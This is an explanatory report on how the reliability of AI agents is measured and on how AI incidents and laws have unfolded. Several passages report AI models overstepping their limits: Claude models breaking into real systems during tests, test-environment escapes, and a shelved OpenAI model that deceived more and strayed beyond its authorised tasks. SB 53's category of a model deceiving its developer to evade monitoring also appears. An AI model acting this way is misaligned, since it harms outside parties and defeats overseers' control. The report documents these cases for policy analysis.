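Tool failures appear more serious under harsher test conditions. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made up to 60 per cent of calls to simulated services fail or respond slowly, compared with 20 per cent in the Princeton team's tests. The share of tasks that models completed at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share they completed all three times fell sharply. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient model, the gap between the two shares grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points.

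Agents clearly improved in calibration and in following rules, such as checking a customer's identity before opening an account. A well-calibrated agent that claims 80 per cent confidence is right about 80 per cent of the time. Early models were often overconfident, but recent ones, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, are much better calibrated. The newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and most of the remaining violations were minor. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common.

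A well-calibrated agent may still give users no way to know which answers to doubt. An agent that gets 70 per cent of its tasks right and reports 70 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. On τ-bench, newer models were better at reporting higher confidence when they succeeded than when they failed. On GAIA, newer models did not improve in this way, and some of the most recent ones were worse.

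The overall reliability score rose only slightly, partly because it excludes safety and so leaves out the improvement in rule-following. Resistance to failing tools and reformatted data makes up two ninths of the score, and most models were already close to the maximum on both, with little room to improve. Accuracy had more room to rise because early models scored much lower on it. The consistency result is firmer evidence of a lag than the comparison of the two overall trends.

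The team lists other limits. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. The team ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, and another might give different results. The safety scores depend on an AI model's judgement, which can be wrong. The team also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where it could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than they were in the tests.

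The tests are also too small to measure rare disasters. Each model made five attempts at each of 26 tasks, or 130 attempts in all. By the rule of three, a model that made no serious errors in those attempts could still make them up to about 2.3 per cent of the time.

### Whether capable models become reliable anyway

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be studied separately from capability, because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a perfect model would also be reliable, since a model that is always right is always consistent and can safely claim complete confidence. But they argue that this has little practical value, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers write harder benchmarks whenever models master the old ones.

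Their own formula shows at what accuracy the objection starts to have force. If an agent's accuracy is a, its average consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.04 at 60 per cent accuracy, which allows almost any level of consistency, but it rises to 0.64 at 90 per cent and 0.92 at 98 per cent. Greater capability therefore does bring consistency, but mostly at high accuracy. An agent can go from 30 to 70 per cent accuracy without becoming any more consistent.

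*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test by Google researchers, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants of a question, the five averaged 86 per cent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 92.4 per cent. The weakest model scored 18.6 per cent.

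Some of the drop from 97 to 86 per cent comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The drop is not evidence of a new defect, but it matters to anyone who wants to automate a job, because a job usually consists of many questions.

Models also fail more often on this exam than on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They wanted to find weaknesses, and found them mainly in vision, which accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Since the exam is new, it shows how consistent models are now, but not whether their consistency is improving faster or slower than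 their capabilities.

The Princeton formula gives models credit for failing every time, but the exam does not. This helps explain why the most accurate models also score as the most consistent on the exam, while small models often matched large ones in the Princeton tests.

### Task lengths at 50 and 80 per cent success

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability at a stated level of reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff run a model about six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and then fit a curve that gives the chance of success for each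 task length. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is found in the same way.

A model with a 50 per cent success rate across a set of tasks may always succeed on some and always fail on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. By the Princeton formula, it was perfectly consistent on most of these tasks.

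METR's 2025 paper found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and attributed the growth partly to "greater reliability" and to models' ability to recover from their mistakes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

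If reliability lagged behind capability, the 80 per cent horizon would grow more slowly than the 50 per cent one. METR's figures for earlier models can be compared with those for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform* when METR published them.

| Model | METR's task set | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Original | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
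| GPT-5, August 2025 | Original | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Enlarged, 2026 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Enlarged, 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

On the original tasks, the 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons both grew roughly 25-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On the enlarged set, between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon grew about 200-fold, doubling every four and a half months, and the 80 per cent horizon grew about 100-fold, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon would therefore lag modestly behind the 50 per cent horizon.

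The difference in growth between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. After METR corrected an error in its method in March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that models had nearly exhausted the available tasks. The range implies that the 50 per cent horizon grew between 80-fold and nearly 1,000-fold, so the 80 per cent horizon may have grown faster. METR describes the two trends as very similar.

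Other analysts have checked the method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. It found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking half an hour, while beyond half an hour difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The two horizons passed through different parts of this scale, so equal growth in them need not mean equal progress.

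If an agent were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. The actual fraction was less than a fifth for GPT-5 and about a fourteenth for Opus 4.6. The models therefore fail on short tasks more often than they would if they made mistakes at a steady rate, probably because some short tasks need a skill that they lack.

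Many uses require reliability far above 80 per cent. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. Extrapolating the curve for GPT-5 gives a 99 per cent horizon of about half a minute. The same calculation gives nine seconds for Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, which mainly shows that the curve cannot be extrapolated that far. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend, but nobody has measured whether they do.

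### Failures on the same tasks and on longer ones

METR's curves are good evidence against the idea that AI is becoming less reliable at any given task. They imply that, on tasks of about an hour, GPT-4 failed nearly nine times in ten and Opus 4.6, released three years later, failed one time in five. Rabanser and colleagues' accuracy figures also show improvement. Reliability in this sense has improved quickly, and the complaint that it lags is about how uneven the improvement has been.

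*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on the failures of AI agents, describes real progress in some areas but warns that higher benchmark scores do not show that developers have solved the problem of mistakes accumulating over many steps.

Users may notice less improvement than the curves show, because they ask for longer tasks as models improve. Somebody who always gives a model the longest task it can complete half the time will see it fail half the time, however fast models improve. Each failure also wastes more work. GPT-4 wasted a few minutes' worth when it failed at the limit of its ability, but a model with a 27-hour horizon can waste more than three working days' worth.

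METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can check the answers. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result rather than relying on automatic checks. The November tests included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful.

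Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on work that its own staff do. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee. This is a test of quality more than of consistency, because a model can be predictable and still fall short of the standard every time.

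### Total failures as use grows

The failure rate on hour-long tasks fell a little more than fourfold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, so total failures on these tasks rose if people gave AI more than about four and a half times as many of them. They almost certainly did, because few people would give an hour's work to a program that fails nine times in ten, and people delegate more of this work as reliability improves.

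AI companies have begun to publish figures on how well their models do the work their own staff give them. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed an estimated 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The failure rate therefore fell from 77 to 54 per cent, but the agents still failed at more of these tasks in October than in March if staff gave them at least 43 per cent more of them.

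Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company figures with forecasts based on METR's work. At 80 per cent success, the forecasts gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap with OpenAI's figure grew between June and October. The forecasts were extrapolated from an index of other benchmarks, not measured by METR, so the extrapolation may explain part of the gap. The company figures are also biased, because staff choose which tasks to give the models and may choose harder ones as the models improve.

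A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools that help a person from systems that act alone. A programmer who reviews an agent's code before using it usually loses only a little time to a mistake, but when an agent issues refunds with nobody checking, the mistake reaches the customer. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks can be a useful assistant and still be unfit to work unsupervised. As companies remove the people who used to catch failures, the total harm could rise even if the number of failures stayed the same.

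Current tests cannot measure the reliability of AI agents in the engineering sense. That requires an agreed definition of failure, a known pattern of use and stated operating conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents do not yet have any of these. An agent may reach the right result by breaking a rule, and it may encounter websites and requests that its developers did not anticipate. Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as a first step, noting that software engineers also counted defects before they had formal models. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that, for systems that act in the world or keep a memory, it matters whether they can recover from errors and whether people can audit and restrain them.

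Records from deployed systems can cover millions of requests and could provide more evidence about reliability than any benchmark, but only if people notice the errors and report them. American hospitals seldom did this with medical devices before 1990.

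## AI incidents and AI rules, in order of date

Some governments now require AI companies to report serious failures, much as American hospitals have had to report medical device failures since 1990. These laws define how much harm makes a failure serious, and whether AI rules came before or after the first major incident depends on which definition is used.

### How much harm makes an incident major

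California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, sets high thresholds for the models and risks it covers. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

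Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert the relevant authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Four things count:

- somebody steals or tampers with the model, and a person is hurt or killed as a result;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and a person is hurt or killed;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

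The European Union's AI Act has a much lower threshold. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes a single death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. By that measure of harm, major incidents go back at least to 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. No publicly known incident had met California's threshold by early December 2026.

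Several recent events were closer in kind than in casualties to the incidents that SB 53 describes. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The AI did most of the work, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps. *Executive Order N-9-26*, which the Governor of California signed in September 2026, refers to several apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with the help of AI products.

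Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt by the models to hide it. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

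SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report these four incidents, since they apparently injured nobody and did not involve the deception that the fourth category requires. Regulators would still want to know about them, because two protections, the barrier around the test and the model's own caution, failed together. An aviation authority would expect a report of a near miss like this.

No official count of AI incidents exists yet. California's first public summary is due from January 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals. Volunteers have collected cases in the AI Incident Database since 2020, mostly from the news. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) counted 233 cases in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023. Like the newspaper stories about software glitches, this count does not give a failure rate.

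### Harms and rules on one timeline

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| By 2019 | The Dutch tax authority, using a risk-scoring program, wrongly accuses thousands of parents of benefit fraud | Harm |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | Rule, mixed |
| August 2023 | China's rules for generative AI services take effect | Rule, mostly anticipatory |
| February 2024 | A 14-year-old in Florida dies by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot | Harm |
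| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with duties that start in stages | Rule, mixed |
| April 2025 | A 16-year-old in California dies by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT | Harm |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Rule, anticipatory |
| October 2025 | The governor signs a law on companion chatbots | Rule, reactive |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports the hacking campaign that used Claude | Harm |
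| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Rule, anticipatory |
| January 2026 | Users of the chatbot Grok produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people | Harm |
| July 2026 | The EU bans AI systems that make such images without consent, and postpones other parts of the AI Act | Rule, reactive |
| July to September 2026 | Anthropic, Meta and Google disclose break-ins during tests | Harm |
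| October 2026 | The US Federal Trade Commission confirms that it has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI | Inquiry, reactive |

The AI Act is a mixed case because its parts have different histories. Its longest section covers "high-risk" uses, such as programs that rank job applicants, decide who gets public benefits or help the police. Some of these had already harmed people, as the Dutch case shows, although the Commission was already planning a law before that scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. No one had traced a large accident to such a model when legislators agreed on the chapter, which has applied since August 2025.

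The ban on making intimate images without consent is reactive. It was not in the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, and the preamble of the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the spread of "nudification" apps to justify it. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

California's SB 53 is the clearest anticipatory law, since no disaster prompted it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, it grew out of an expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow that plan, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents. California was well placed to act first because, by the state's count,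 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies are based there.

New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers passed in June 2025, follows the same model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with a memorandum complaining that its duties were too broad and vague. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law and gave the state's financial regulator power to write detailed rules. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models. None of the three states' laws sets a maximum failure rate, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their requirements under transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

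California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, did follow deaths. The mother of the boy in Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024, and a state senator introduced the bill three months later. The second family sued OpenAI while the legislature was considering the bill. OpenAI has denied responsibility for that death. Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, about 20 months after the Florida boy's death, and it took effect on the same day as SB 53. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine.

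The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, and its AI inquiries were reactive. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) describes a second probe, begun in the summer of 2026, in which the FTC reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which dates from 1938, so it needed no new rule. That power could also give companies' voluntary promises some legal force, because the agency can treat a broken public promise as deception.

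### From a legal duty to a usable test

A law can be in force for years before anyone knows how to comply with it. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life. That is close to a legal duty to be reliable, but a company that sells a program for ranking job applicants cannot test whether it meets this standard without knowing which errors to count, how many applications to test, whether to reword them and repeat the test, and what result is good enough.

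In the EU, harmonised standards are supposed to answer such questions. They come about in four steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard on a particular duty.
2. Their joint AI committee writes a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
3. The Commission checks that the finished standard matches the law.
4. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

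After the fourth step, regulators must presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the duty the standard covers. Companies may ignore the standard, but must then show in some other way that they comply.

The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. Between the request and the first standard, the time horizons that METR measures grew from minutes to about a day.

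Adam Leon Smith, who has helped to develop AI standards, gives several reasons for the delay. The work is complex, the standards bodies have limited resources, and the committee, one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation, has to reach consensus. The Act also asks for things that no international standard covered. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that in 2024, because of "the specificities of the European context", the committee declined to develop two central standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with the international bodies. Most existing risk standards help an organisation to manage threats to itself, while the Act addresses threats to other people.

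In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts was to finish the six most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards ready by the end of 2026. Faster drafting risks reducing public scrutiny further, since standards committees already work mostly out of public view. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog, announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that it had taken up the lack of transparency.

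Because the standards were late, the EU postponed the duties that depend on them. The amending regulation of July 2026 moved the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation came into force six days before the first set of rules would have applied. It also clarified that a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. In 1976, American legislators similarly let existing medical devices stay on sale.

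In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the delay addressed the wrong problem, because the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the amendments only bought time. The delay may still have been the sensible choice, since companies would otherwise have faced fines for missing a target that nobody had defined. But it also means Europeans will have waited more than seven years from the proposal to the last of the Act's main protections.

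The finished standards might not set a limit on how often an AI system can fail. The draft on risk management, summarised in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, requires each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It resembles the aircraft standard DO-178 in this respect, but an airliner also needs a certificate from an outside authority, whereas under the AI Act companies will assess most high-risk uses themselves.

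General-purpose models have no harmonised standard, and the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. The Commission directs companies to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which does not carry the same legal presumption as a harmonised standard.

### What NIST and ISO have produced

The two other main sources of shared standards have been faster, but their documents are more general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The framework lists "valid and reliable" first among the qualities of a trustworthy system and takes its definition of reliability from the international vocabulary. It is voluntary and has no pass mark.

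In February 2026 NIST started a programme on standards for AI agents. In early consultations, it asked how to keep agents secure from attack, how to identify them, and how to control what they may access. The answers would help a bank that lets an agent move money, but they would not limit how often the agent may send it to the wrong account. NIST has separately drafted guidance on running automated benchmarks. This is more relevant to reliability, because a failure rate means little unless different laboratories would measure it in the same way.

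The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish AI standards. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, and companies can pay an auditor to certify that they meet it. It covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certified company can still sell an unreliable product. ISO/IEC TS 4213 explains how to measure the accuracy of programs that sort things into categories, such as spam filters. An agent that takes 50 actions to book a trip is much harder to score and may need many separate measurements, as the reliability metrics from Princeton show.

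None of these documents gives a buyer a reliability figure to put in a contract, whereas the American armed forces could put one in contracts for electronic equipment after 1957.

### Company standards that apply before release

Companies can act sooner than any of these bodies, and at least one did in 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive than its predecessors and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

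OpenAI found the failure in testing and it never reached customers, which is what the whole field aims for. The case also shows that a company's tests can produce a result the company does not want, which outsiders had reason to doubt. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how bad the model was, where the company had set the limit, or whether the next model passed by a wide margin. Boeing's staff had likewise reviewed their own company's aircraft before the 737 MAX crashes.

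Critics of voluntary standards point out that a company can change them. Anthropic had said from 2023 that it would pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited this decision. Anthropic's argument is serious, but it applies to any promise that would put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors did not make it too, so it also supports binding rules.

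Outsiders also depend on the companies for information. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that one of them was told the problem was how they had communicated with METR. The three accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, while OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. In November 2026 METR published an assessment for which it had examined internal data at Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative from the published version, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

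SB 53 deals with part of this problem. A large developer in California must now follow the safety plan it has published, and must publish its reasons within 30 days if it changes the plan significantly. It still writes the plan itself and may black out passages to protect trade secrets or security. The law also protects employees who report dangers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group it covers. It mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a danger may have less protection.

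### The argument over acting early

In his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom agreed with the bill's author that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous. Few people in the debate say that governments should wait for deaths, and the disagreement is about how much a government has to know before it can write a useful rule.

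In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. They defend SB 53 as a way to reduce the dilemma, because the reports it requires give officials evidence for the next law. Their argument updates Collingridge's case for policies that people can easily correct.

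Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell go further in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), arguing that a high standard of evidence favors whoever already controls the data. They compare calls for more research on AI with the tobacco industry's use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. They propose requiring documentation, testing and disclosure first, because officials will never have the evidence if nobody has to collect it.

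Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt dangerous uses slowly and existing safety rules restrict those uses. They think this will give society time to learn from small failures. They worry more about drastic early measures, such as restricting who may build powerful models, which they think would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everybody else less able to adapt.

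Both sides accept mandatory reporting. They disagree about limits on what companies may build or release before anybody has been hurt, and that question depends largely on whether people could repair the damage from the first very bad failure. After a disaster like a steamboat explosion, which would be terrible for the victims, regulators could learn from it and do better. Learning afterwards would be of little use if the failure were an engineered epidemic. The incidents of 2026 lend some support to each side. Models did alarming things outside their boundaries, but companies found and disclosed those failures before they caused great damage.

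### Whether small incidents bring good rules

The unnamed executive cited by Stuart Russell thought governments would need a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl before they regulated AI. More hopefully, a small but frightening incident might be enough. No one has studied this systematically for AI, but Balleisen's conditions for major reform after disasters can serve as a rough test. Two were met in 2026, because stalled proposals already existed and a series of similar incidents renewed pressure for reform. The others were missing, because the break-ins had no victims the public could picture and few people could imagine the same thing happening to them.

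California's response was also mixed. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law setting up independent organisations to check AI systems for risk. The scheme is voluntary, according to the Office of Senator McNerney, who introduced the bill. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to plan further measures, including a way to shut down dangerous models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that this "kill switch" had been part of a bill he vetoed two years earlier. The incidents had revived an existing proposal, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

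The resulting recommendations, published in November in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cite "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments. The state would set minimum standards, instead of leaving this to the companies, and would require independent testing during training, before release and afterwards. Officials could order a shutdown in an emergency. They could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, although none of the disclosed break-ins involved that. The incidents thus led to proposals that go further than the 2025 law, much as Kahn found with environmental disasters. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

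Britain is seeking an international agreement first. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that a British AI bill should come after these principles. The proposal is meant to anticipate problems, but its principles are further from a usable test than the AI Act was in 2021, and the Act's first harmonised standard took another five years.

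### The five dates

| | Chatbots and other general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| First serious harm | By 2024, in deaths that families attribute to chatbots; none yet on the scale that SB 53 defines |
| First systematic reliability method | 2025–26, METR's time horizons and the Princeton metrics |
| First shared standard | 2023, NIST's voluntary framework; none yet for how often a system may fail |
| First binding rule | 2023 in China, mainly on content; 2025 in the EU; 2026 in California |
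| First measured effect | None |
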